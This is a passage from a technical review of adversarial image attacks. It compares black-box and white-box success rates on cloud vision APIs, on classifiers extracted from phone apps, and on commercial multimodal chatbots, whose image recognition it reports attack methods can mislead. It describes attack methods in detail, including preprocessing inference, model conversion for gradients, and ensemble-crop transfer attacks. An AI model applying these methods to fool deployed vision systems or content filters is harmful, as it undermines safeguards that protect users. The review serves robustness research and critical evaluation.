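A laboratory attack that perturbs an image already resized to the network's 224-by-224 input avoids the problems caused by encoding and resizing. Even if it never uses the weights or gradients, it relies on knowing the input size and resizing method, and on knowing that the network accepts fractional values. It is therefore black-box with respect to the network but not to the whole service. Its success rate shows what an attacker could achieve after learning the preprocessing, and its query count omits the queries needed to learn it.

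Wu and colleagues' results support the claim that a success rate measured on a bare network can be too high for the same network behind an API. This criticism doesn't apply to attacks that researchers ran on live services, because those rates already include any losses from encoding and resizing. SimBA, for example, succeeded about 70% of the time on Google Cloud Vision, so Wu and colleagues' results don't support a general claim that query attacks fail on commercial APIs.

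### How much an informed attacker recovers

Wu and colleagues compare the whole API pipeline with a local model, so their results don't separate the effects of the individual steps. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) tested the steps one at a time on ResNet-18, a public ImageNet network. Their attacks used only the labels the model returned. They measured the average L2 size of the change needed for a wrong label rather than a success rate, so a larger number means a weaker attack. The table shows their results for HopSkipJump when any wrong label counted as success.

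| Step before the network | Attack that ignores the step | Attack that accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 16 brightness levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

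The rise from 3.6 to 25.5 for bilinear resizing is not a direct comparison, because the two numbers refer to pictures of different sizes. The same average change per value gives a 4.6 times larger L2 length in the 1,024-pixel picture because it has more values. After adjusting for this, the attack that ignored bilinear resizing changed each value about 1.5 times as much on average as the attack on the bare network. For resizing that keeps single pixels, the average change per value was the same as on the bare network. The informed attack did better because it did not change the discarded pixels.

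Sitawarin and colleagues' method for resizing starts by shrinking the picture to the network's input size. The service then has nothing left to resize, and an ordinary query attack works on the small picture. If the attacker needs a full-size picture, a final calculation finds the smallest change to the original that produces the same small picture:

$$x'_{\text{large}} = x_{\text{large}} + M^{+}\,(x'_{\text{small}} - x_{\text{small}})$$

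$M$ is the table of weights that turns the large picture into the small one. Its pseudo-inverse, $M^{+}$, gives the smallest change to the large picture, in L2 norm, that produces the desired change in the small one. In the row of eight pixels, the smallest change that raises the first new pixel by 6 is to add 6 to the second and third old pixels and leave the others unchanged.

An attacker can also discover the preprocessing through queries. The attacker first finds two pictures that differ by a single step in one pixel value but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Further small changes to these pictures are likely to alter at least one label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and changes both pictures in ways that this step would cancel. If the labels stay the same over repeated tests, the guess is probably right.

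Sitawarin and colleagues tested this method on classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It took an average of 49 queries to identify a common resizing step, 70 for the JPEG quality and 632 for an arbitrary resizing step with an output between 200 and 800 pixels. The attacker needs to do this only once and can use the result for every later picture. In two of their tests, one with resizing and one with JPEG, attacks made without this knowledge stopped improving after about 10,000 queries and never caught up with the informed attacks.

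The recovery is less complete when a service combines several steps. In a targeted test, another label-only attack needed an average change of 19.1 on the bare network. When the system resized the picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 and applied JPEG at quality 60, the uninformed attack needed 283.1 and the informed attack 153.7. Adjusted for picture size, the average change per value was 3.2 times as large as on the bare network for the uninformed attack and 1.8 times for the informed one. The claim in the paper's abstract that attacks can be as effective as against the model alone holds for cropping and simple resizing, but not for this combination.

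### Would a white-box attack lose success too?

Wu and colleagues measured how much black-box success falls between a local model and an API, but they didn't measure white-box success through the same API, which also determines the gap. Suppose a black-box attack succeeds 80% of the time locally and 50% through the API. If white-box success is 100% in both settings, the gap grows from 20 to 50 points. If white-box success instead falls to 90% through the API, the gap there is 40 points, and 10 points of the 30-point black-box loss are unrelated to hidden gradients.

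Bilinear resizing should hinder a white-box attacker very little under an L-infinity budget. In the row of eight pixels, an attacker can raise the first new pixel by 12 and lower the second by 12 by making the same changes to the old pixels that determine each one. No value moves by more than 12, and the network receives the intended picture. This works whenever the new pixels depend on separate sets of old ones, except where a value is too close to 0 or 255 to move fully. The white-box attacker also gets the slopes for the large picture from a single backward pass, which includes the resizing step and assigns a slope of zero to pixels that don't affect the resized picture.

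JPEG is harder to handle because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation yields no useful gradient. An attacker who ignores this can succeed less often, even with access to the model's weights. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) examines how filters in front of a classifier affect white-box attacks and recommends accounting for the filters when computing the attack. For JPEG, the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, as Sitawarin and colleagues did in their black-box attack. That attack needed a smaller change to the image with JPEG than without it (1.5 compared with 3.6), and a white-box attacker could also use it.

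Sitawarin and colleagues describe preprocessing defences as largely ineffective against white-box attacks. Most of the loss in attack success from common resizing and compression therefore probably comes from what the black-box attacker doesn't know about the system. Part of the gap between black-box and white-box success thus comes from hidden preprocessing rather than hidden gradients. An attacker can often identify that preprocessing with a few hundred queries.

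### The price and time of queries

Wu and colleagues report that a commercial service charges about $1 per 1,000 requests and takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer each one. In 2019, Guo and colleagues gave Google's price as $1.50 per 1,000. The table uses Wu and colleagues' price and full range of response times to estimate the cost and duration of several attacks from their query counts, assuming that the attacker sends one request at a time.

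| Queries per picture | Example | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 632 | Identifying an arbitrary resizing step, once per service | $0.63 | 5–21 minutes |
| 1,000 | The limit in Wu and colleagues' test | $1 | 8–33 minutes |
| 5,000 | The limit for SimBA on Google Cloud Vision | $5 | 42 minutes–2.8 hours |
| 11,550 | Median for Ilyas and colleagues' attack with all probabilities | $11.55 | 1.6–6.4 hours |
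| 2,700,000 | Median for their attack with only the top label | $2,700 | 16–63 days |

For a single valuable picture, only the last attack is clearly impractical. Expense and time matter more to researchers, who need many pictures to measure a reliable success rate. Testing 1,000 pictures with 1,000 queries each could cost $1,000 and take 6 to 23 days. Wu and colleagues ran one of their benchmarks on only 100 pictures because even that took 120 hours, and they estimated that 1,000 pictures could take more than 50 days.

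Some attacks on live services finish much sooner. Bhagoji and colleagues misled Clarifai's filter in about a minute per picture. Attackers can also send requests in parallel. Wu and colleagues attacked several pictures at once, which cut the total time by an average factor of five without significantly changing the success rate or the number of queries. The service still charges for every request, so this doesn't save money.

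## Phone apps: both kinds of attack on the same deployed models

When an app runs its classifier on the phone, anyone who installs it has a copy of the weights and can compare attacks that use them with attacks that don't. Cloud services don't allow this comparison. Queries to the phone are also free and practically unlimited.

Many of these models use TFLite, Google's phone format, which doesn't compute gradients. *ModelObfuscator* describes this as a protective measure, while *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to optimisation for speed. Attackers could read the weights but not easily compute gradients from them, so early attacks on apps relied on surrogates.

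### Attacks through the public parent

App developers usually start from a public network, such as Google's MobileNet, and retrain some of its layers on their own pictures rather than train a network from scratch. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) exploited this habit in *Robustness of on-device Models*. They searched 62,822 Android apps and found 267 TFLite models in 101 of them. After they set aside 182 identical models, 43 of the remaining 85 closely resembled a public model in structure.

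They picked ten of the 43 and collected ten images for each. They then ran eleven attacks on each model's public parent and tested the altered images on the app's model. The attacks succeeded 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% when they were run on a randomly chosen public model instead. They succeeded more often when the app's model was more similar to its parent, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten models.

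Both averages probably include errors that the models made before any attack. With random surrogates, all eleven attacks scored 20% on a Pokémon classifier, and ten of the eleven scored 30% on a skin cancer classifier. Such different attacks would be unlikely to agree so closely unless the models already misclassified two of the ten Pokémon images and three of the ten skin cancer images. If so, the attacks with random surrogates caused almost no additional errors, and knowing the parent added about 16 points to the success rate.

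Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, built a better surrogate by retraining the parent to distinguish only two classes, the one under attack and the one the target most often confuses with it. They tested it on their own flower classifier, using a single-step attack with a perturbation budget of 0.025. The attack succeeded 16% of the time with the unmodified parent and 40% of the time with the two-class surrogate.

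They also attacked 53 apps containing retrained public models and reported success on 38 of the apps (71.7%). In the three apps they describe most fully, the attack misled the model on 94%, 76% and 56% of 50 images. Neither study measured a white-box rate, so the remaining gap was unknown.

### Restoring the gradients

In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched 173,905 Google Play apps and extracted 244 TFLite models. Existing software could convert only 16 of these to PyTorch, which, unlike TFLite, computes gradients. Their tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%). It replaces operations that exist only in TFLite with standard equivalents and turns compressed whole-number weights back into decimals. The other 18 models contained custom or outdated operations for which REOM found no equivalent.

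The researchers checked the copies by feeding random inputs to each pair of models and dividing the average difference in output by the output range. The result was below 0.001 for most models but as high as 0.08 for some. This is a weak test, because two models can agree on random inputs and still differ on photographs.

The attack experiments used a separate set of nine classifiers from Huang and colleagues' study and TensorFlow Hub, Google's public model library, so the 89.03% success rate doesn't describe the 244 models from the app search. Zhou and colleagues chose the nine because large public image collections were available for their tasks, which range from recognising fruit and sign language to diagnosing skin cancer and plant diseases. On real test images, the converted copies' accuracy was within 0.5 percentage points of the originals' for eight of the models and within 1.4 points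 for the ninth.

The researchers built the adversarial images on the converted copy, then tested them on the original TFLite model. Any conversion error would therefore tend to lower the measured white-box success rate.

### From 10.23% to 89.03%

In the paper's main result, success rose from 10.23% to 89.03%, and perturbations shrank from 1.0 to 0.01, when Zhou and colleagues used the converted copy instead of a surrogate. The surrogate was the most similar public model from TensorFlow Hub, which they had retrained on images they collected. Both success rates come from projected gradient descent on one of the nine models, an ImageNet classifier, with any wrong label counting as success.

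The two attacks had the same goal and test set, and both rates count only images that the target had classified correctly. But the surrogate attack's budget was 100 times larger. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) repeats the two percentages without mentioning this difference.

Zhou and colleagues also ran both attacks at each budget, so the gap can be calculated at equal budgets. The table gives their untargeted results for projected gradient descent. The last column is the converted copy's rate at a budget of 0.01 minus the surrogate's rate at 1.0, as in the headline comparison.

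| Model | Converted copy, budget 0.01 | Converted copy, budget 1.0 | Surrogate, budget 1.0 | Gap at 1.0 (points) | Difference with mixed budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 89.03% | 99.65% | 10.23% | 89.4 | +78.8 |
| Plants | 72.31% | 99.92% | 41.40% | 58.5 | +30.9 |
| Cassava disease | 57.97% | 99.87% | 30.86% | 69.0 | +27.1 |
| Birds | 56.00% | 99.49% | 27.72% | 71.8 | +28.3 |
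| Insects | 41.82% | 96.27% | 23.89% | 72.4 | +17.9 |
| Fruit | 2.90% | 99.55% | 4.02% | 95.5 | −1.1 |
| Skin cancer | 1.91% | 100% | 3.02% | 97.0 | −1.1 |
| Plant disease | 0.80% | 100% | 1.96% | 98.0 | −1.2 |
| Sign language | 0.60% | 100% | 12.42% | 87.6 | −11.8 |

For the ImageNet model, the headline difference of 78.8 points understates the gap because it reflects a change in budget as well as access. At a budget of 1.0, access to gradients raises success by 89.4 points. Reducing the budget to 0.01 then lowers success by 10.6 points. For four other models, the same mixed comparison makes the surrogate attack look more successful than the gradient attack, although the gradient attack leads by 88 to 98 points when the budgets are equal.

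The size of the gap also depends on the budget. Averaged over the nine models, attacks using the converted copies succeeded on 36% of images at a budget of 0.01, 51% at 0.1 and 99% at 1.0, while attacks using the surrogates succeeded on 1%, 5% and 17%. The average gap grew from 35 to 82 percentage points. If transfer keeps improving at larger budgets, the gap must shrink, because the white-box rate is already close to 100%.

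Targeted attacks show a similar pattern. At a budget of 1.0, they succeeded on 72% to 100% of images with the converted copies and on at most 11% with the surrogates. At smaller budgets, the targeted rates are less reliable. On the fruit model, success with the converted copy fell from 2.90% to 1.61% when the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.1. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack less successful, so these rates must understate what an attacker could achieve.

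### How small is 0.01?

Zhou and colleagues measure the budget as an L2 distance but don't give the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 224 by 224, a budget of 0.01 allows an average change of about 0.007 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and a budget of 1.0 allows about 0.66 steps.

An ordinary image file stores colour values in whole steps. On this scale, an L2 budget of 0.01 would allow at most six of them to change by one step each, while a budget of 1.0 would allow about 65,000 such changes. The 89.03% would therefore apply only to an attacker who feeds decimal numbers directly to the model. Saving the image normally would remove most of the perturbation, and a camera couldn't reproduce it. The white-box rates at 1.0 are more relevant to practice, though rounding could reduce them too.

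Small perturbations also put the surrogate at a disadvantage. In Liu and colleagues' tests on open networks, few untargeted adversarial images transferred when the changes averaged one or two steps, but most did at about 23 steps. The surrogate's 10.23% fits that pattern. The gap would probably have been much smaller at 16/255, a common budget for transfer attacks, because that budget permits an L2 change of about 24.

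### Would a stronger black-box attack have done better?

Zhou and colleagues used a fairly basic surrogate attack, with one surrogate and ordinary gradient steps, and without the ensembles or averaging that help adversarial images transfer. Huang and Chen more than doubled success on their flower classifier by using a two-class surrogate, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues' attack could have been improved. But Huang and Chen's single-step attack allowed an L2 change of up to about 9.7 for a picture of the same size, so the improvement may not carry over to an L2 budget of 1.0.

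A query attack might have narrowed the gap further. Zhou and colleagues ran two to check that the converted copies behaved like the originals, but only at an L2 budget of 15, not at the budgets in the table. Estimating the full gradient by finite differences takes 301,056 queries for a picture of this size. At 100 queries per second, an attack with 400 steps, each needing one such estimate, would take two weeks per image. Random-direction methods need far fewer queries, but some models return scores rounded to 8 bits, which makes gradients harder to estimate.

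In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared query attacks with attacks labelled white-box on models from apps. They collected 245 distinct models from 62,583 apps and allowed an L-infinity change of 16/255. They counted a model as defeated if an untargeted attack succeeded on at least 80% of the test images.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, the most successful white-box method, defeated 80 of the 177 models that developers had left unprotected. Even with no limit on queries, the NES query attack defeated 31, or 39% as many, and a label-only boundary attack defeated 20.

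This share counts models rather than images. If a white-box attack succeeds on 85% of images and NES on 79%, the model counts as defeated by the white-box attack but not by NES, although the gap is only 6 percentage points.

The white-box counts are also uncertain. Deng and colleagues write that they couldn't compute gradients for TFLite models, which made up 98 of the 177. That leaves 79 models, but Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated 80, so at least one of those results, and possibly many, must come from something other than the model's own gradients. Projected gradient descent also defeated fewer models than the single-step attack, 68 compared with 77, which suggests that the iterative attacks weren't running at full strength. A converter like REOM might have raised the white-box count and widened the gap.

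For many models, the main practical obstacle was feeding them pictures correctly. Popular attack software worked directly on only 16 of the 245 models. After Deng and colleagues worked out input formats, labels and preprocessing from the apps' code and adapted the attacks, at least one attack defeated 116 of the models. As with cloud services, some of the protection came from details outside the network.

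Compression made a smaller difference. Developers often compress models by storing their weights as 8-bit whole numbers. Deng and colleagues compared compressed and uncompressed versions of 20 models and found that white-box success was generally 5% to 10% lower on the compressed ones at a budget of 0.02. The success of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell by only 1% to 2%.

Wu, Gong and colleagues converted 100 commercial models to a form with gradients, tested them, and found 56 vulnerable. This share is close to the 47% that Deng and colleagues found, but each team counted models by its own criteria.

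| Study | Apps searched | Models found | What the researchers attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 62,822 | 267 | 10 models, through surrogates | 23% success with the known parent, 7% with a random one |
| Huang and Chen | 63,112 | 1,345 | 53 apps, through surrogates | 38 apps misled |
| Deng and colleagues | 62,583 | 245 distinct | 245 models, with several kinds of attack | 116 models defeated |
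| Wu, Gong and colleagues | about 15,000 | 800 distinct | 100 models, with gradients | 56 models vulnerable |
| Zhou and colleagues | 173,905 | 244 | 9 other models, both ways | 96–100% success with gradients, 2–41% with surrogates, at a budget of 1.0 |

### When the secrecy is lost

A vendor who tested the plant disease model with Zhou and colleagues' surrogate at a budget of 1.0 would have recorded a success rate of 2%. Attacks that used the converted copy at the same budget succeeded on every image. The low rate reflected what the attacker could do with the file at the time, so it did not show that the model could resist attack. For a model that ships to customers, the white-box rate is the safer basis for decisions.

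Such protection can disappear quickly and for many models at once. In 2022, Deng and colleagues described reversing TFLite models as "known to be impossible so far". Wu, Gong and colleagues reported a converter for in-app models the same year, and Zhou and colleagues' tool later handled more than 90% of the TFLite models they had collected. Once a converter exists, it can work on models that vendors released years earlier. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) demonstrated a gradient attack on the nudity detector that Google supplies for Android phones.

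Encrypting or obfuscating the model file makes extraction harder. Deng and colleagues extracted models from only 13 of 70 apps that used such measures, compared with 241 of 246 that didn't. Sun and colleagues, cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), had more success, extracting models from 66% of the apps that protected them. The phone has to decrypt a model to run it, so a determined attacker may find it in memory. ModelObfuscator's scrambling adds about 20% to storage and almost nothing to running time. But Huang, Zheng and colleagues (*SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, 2026) report that later research found it vulnerable, and they consider existing defences only partial.

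Keeping the file secret doesn't rule out other attacks either. Among the protected models in Deng and colleagues' collection, at least one attack defeated 7 of the 27 that they could extract and run outside the app, and 9 of the 33 that they could only query. Query access can therefore be enough, but because the two groups contain different models, the results don't show that extraction is useless to an attacker. In a separate test, the researchers used 50,000 queries to train a surrogate for a dashcam app's traffic-light classifier. Eight of ten targeted images then fooled the app's model, which had only four possible labels.

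But having the file doesn't give an attacker control over the pictures the model receives on someone else's phone. Huang, Zheng and colleagues regard control of the victim's input as a strong assumption. It is realistic for a content filter, where the sender chooses the picture, but much less so for a skin cancer app whose users photograph their own skin. The white-box rates are for attackers who can deliver the altered picture intact.

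Attackers can also use a leaked model against related ones. Hu and colleagues, whose work the same survey describes, used models from Android apps as surrogates to attack the iPhone versions. By the same logic, a vendor who runs one model both in an app and on its own servers gives attackers a copy of the hosted model, so hiding the one on the server does little to keep its gradients secret.

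## Multimodal AI models used to recognise images

A classifier in a phone app chooses from a fixed list of labels, but much image recognition now uses general multimodal AI models, which can answer in ordinary sentences when a user asks what is in a picture. In these models, one network, the image encoder, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a second, the language model, uses those numbers to write the answer.

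Many open multimodal models reuse a public image encoder, often a version of CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for instance, contain the same CLIP encoder. An attacker can therefore attack the encoder alone. If the attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the encoder's output resembles its output for a bus, the language model will probably describe a bus.

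### Moving one picture's representation towards another's

The usual attack starts from two pictures, the source $x$ and a target picture $x_{\text{tar}}$ that shows what the model should report. It looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{tar}})\big), \qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate encoder and $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that summarises the whole picture. A cosine closer to 1 means the two lists are more alike. Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers for each picture, (1, 0) for the dog and (0, 1) for the bus, which have a cosine of 0. If the altered dog gives (0.6, 0.8), its cosine is 0.8 with the bus and 0.6 with the original dog, so the encoder now places it nearer the bus.

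The attacker solves this with projected gradient descent, using the surrogate's gradients. An untargeted version pushes the representation away from $f(x)$ and needs no target image.

### Bard and other chatbots in 2023

In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on commercial chatbots. They used open encoders and open multimodal models to make untargeted adversarial images, and counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot misidentified the main object. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard, 26% against Microsoft's Bing Chat and 86% against Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

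Getting a chatbot to report a particular wrong object was much harder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the same optimisation method for targeted attacks in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, and it succeeded on 9% of pictures with GPT-4o, 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4% with Gemini 2.0.

### Random crops and three surrogates

Li and colleagues looked at why targeted images failed and found that the changes were spread almost evenly over the picture and contained little recognisable detail. Some models detected that something was odd without identifying the target. Gemini 2.0, for example, gave vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 45% to 76% of the failed attacks on it, depending on the method.

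The paper's own attack, M-Attack, adds one operation. At every step it takes a random crop covering 50% to 100% of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size and moves its representation towards the target's. Because the crop changes at each step, many overlapping parts of the picture must resemble the target, which forces the attack to draw finer detail. Matching whole pictures without crops gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models, which suggests that it overfitted to the surrogates. Very small crops also did badly, with success on GPT-4o falling from 95% to 57% when they covered 10% to 40% of the picture.

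M-Attack also averages the objective over three CLIP encoders, an ensemble like the one Liu and colleagues used on ImageNet networks in 2016. The encoders divide the image into patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, respectively. Small patches contribute detail, and large ones preserve the overall shape. Success on Gemini 2.0 fell from 78% to 39% without the encoder that uses the smallest patches, and success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to 3% without the one that uses the largest.

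Attacks built with a single surrogate model rarely succeed on newer models. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran M-Attack with one CLIP encoder as the surrogate and succeeded on 1% to 2% of images on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. With three encoders, the rates were 23% to 49%.

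Li and colleagues' main test used 100 photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels, with 300 steps per photograph. The table gives the targeted success rates at three L-infinity budgets.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

At 16/255, M-Attack also succeeded on 95% of pictures against GPT-4.5, 94% against o1 and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An older attack that matches whole pictures using a single surrogate model serves as a rough noise control. Its changes were slightly larger in the L2 norm, but it succeeded on at most 2% of pictures against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. M-Attack's success therefore comes from the pattern of its changes rather than their size.

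### When a text answer counts as a success

All of these rates are based on comparing descriptions, not on counting changed labels. The attacked model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and a second language model rates how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score passes a threshold.

Li and colleagues set the threshold for success at 0.3. Their instructions to the judge define 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme with different descriptions, and 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. A picture can therefore count as a success even if the model never named the target's subject. They also ran the attack on 1,000 pictures and reported results at several thresholds.

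| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle holds for 100 pictures at the lowest threshold. The threshold also affects how large the gap between black-box and white-box success could be. Based on the same GPT-4o answers, the gap is at most 13 percentage points at a threshold of 0.3 and at most 77 at 0.8.

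As a check, Li and colleagues wrote several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and had GPT-4o look for them or close synonyms in the answers. They reviewed a fifth of the results by hand. When GPT-4o was the model under attack, 82% of its answers matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% matched at least half and 13% matched all of them, so the attack usually conveys the target's main subject but seldom the whole scene.

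Attack success is harder to score for a description than for a class label, because a description can be partly right. Under the judge's instructions, extra information shouldn't lower the score much unless it contradicts the other text. If the original picture shows a dog and the target shows a bus, an answer that mentions both may therefore pass. An answer that calls the dog a sofa counts as a failed attack, although it would be a success for an untargeted one. The targeted rates therefore don't measure how often a model misdescribes the altered pictures.

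Evaluators can get a class label from a multimodal model by asking for one. For images in ten classes, *Grounding-Driven Attack* lists the classes in the prompt and asks for only the category name, so success can be counted as it is for an ordinary classifier. For untargeted attacks on models that describe images in their own words, *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses CLIP to measure how well the description fits the image, and counts the attack as successful when the fit is too low. By that measure, adversarial images made using one open model misled Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o about 67% of the time.

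Accidental matches with the target are rare at a threshold of 0.5, except on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Yuan, Mao and colleagues ran four weak attacks on 12 models, and the attacks succeeded on 9% to 16% of pictures on Gemma, compared with 0% to 2% on the other 11 models. M-Attack succeeded on only 18.9% on Gemma, so much of its apparent success there may be accidental. A test with unaltered source pictures would show how much.

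### Closed models tested in 2026

Later papers mostly keep the budget of 16/255 and use 1,000 pairs of pictures with a threshold of 0.5, so readers can follow one attack across model generations. The next table compares Li and colleagues' results for M-Attack with those of Yuan, Mao and colleagues, who used the same kinds of surrogates and the same number of steps.

| Vendor | Models tested in 2025 | Models tested in 2026 |
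|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 61.4% | GPT-5.2: 24.0%; GPT-5.4: 23.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0: 44.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 42.9%; Gemini 3 Flash: 26.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 5.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 42.1%; Claude Opus 4.6: 49.2% |

M-Attack became much less effective on OpenAI's models and much more effective on Anthropic's. Differences between the two set-ups can't explain the fall on OpenAI's models, because Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, and found success rates of 68.1% and 23.0% respectively. Neither trend shows how well the models would resist an attacker who had their weights. If a vendor replaced an encoder with one that more closely resembled CLIP, the transfer rate would rise even if white-box attacks succeeded just as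 often on both.

The attacks improved too, tripling the black-box success rate on GPT-5.4 without any more access to the model. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, compared several generations of attacks using the same pictures, five surrogates and budget. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack succeeded 21.9% of the time, their own 2025 method 29.6%, two attacks from early 2026 38.3% and 39.0%, and their newest, IAU-FOA, 67.2%.

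IAU-FOA matches local details as well as the summary of the whole picture. It groups each picture's patches into ten clusters and pairs similar clusters in the source and the target, giving less weight to those without a close match. At every step it brightens, darkens and tints copies of the picture, so that the change it makes doesn't depend on exact brightness or colour. The table shows its results on eleven closed models beside those of the two attacks from early 2026. Jia and colleagues tested the last five models in August 2026.

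| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
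| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Rates from 1,000 pairs seem fairly reproducible. Three teams ran M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 and got 36.9%, 37.9% and 38.3%. Rates from smaller samples can be misleading. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on the first six models in Jia and colleagues' tests with 100 pairs, compared with 75.0% with 1,000 pairs. The two older attacks also scored about 10 points higher on the small sample, so its pictures were probably easier to attack.

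Letting the model reason before it answers does little to stop these attacks. Yuan, Mao and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 44.5% of pictures with the standard version of GPT-5.4 and 46.1% with the reasoning version. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 76.8% and 74.0%. They suggest that reasoning can't correct the encoder's errors. Filtering the picture first has more effect. On the sample of 100 pairs, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. An attacker who knew about the filter might recover some of that loss, as Sitawarin and colleagues' attackers did with resizing.

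### The gap on open-weight models

No white-box success rate has been measured for the closed models, because their weights are secret. Open-weight models could be tested this way, but the papers on M-Attack's successors report only transfer attacks on them. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on an average of 86.3% of pictures across six open models, so the average gap can be at most 13.7 points. The success rate may be inflated, because one of the five surrogates was a small version of InternVL3 and two of the six targets were larger versions of it.

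Some studies report an attack's success both on the model that supplied the gradients and on other open models. Several of them test image-text retrieval, in which a model finds the caption for a picture or the picture for a caption. An attack succeeds if the right match no longer ranks first, and many of these attacks alter the caption as well as the picture. *Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* reports that an existing attack built on a CLIP model succeeded every time on that model. On three others, it succeeded in 52% to 81% of searches for captions and 61% to 84% of searches for pictures. If white-box attacks on those three would also have succeeded every time, the gaps were 16 to 48 points. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) also finds that how well the same attack transfers depends on the pair of models.

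An encoder's training seems to affect how often attacks on it succeed. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack succeeded 82% of the time on the reference CLIP encoder, 52% on the related EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The other encoders' rates are about 30 to 43 points below CLIP's, but their own white-box rates may differ from CLIP's.

There is less evidence for models that answer in text. *ADVEDM* (2025) reports that the success of its two attacks fell by about 20% and 30% when the attacker no longer knew the target model's encoder. But the attacks on unknown encoders were tested on different models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5), so the drop may not be due only to the attacker's reduced access.

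Two other papers have a more suitable design. *QAVA* (2025) attacks InstructBLIP and LLaVA and tests each set of images on both models. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) does the same with LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, computing gradients through the full models with a budget of 4/255. However, both measure the quality of the answers or captions after the attack, not the share of images on which it succeeded. A fall in average quality can come from a few ruined answers or from many slightly worse ones, so it can't be converted into a percentage-point gap in success rate.

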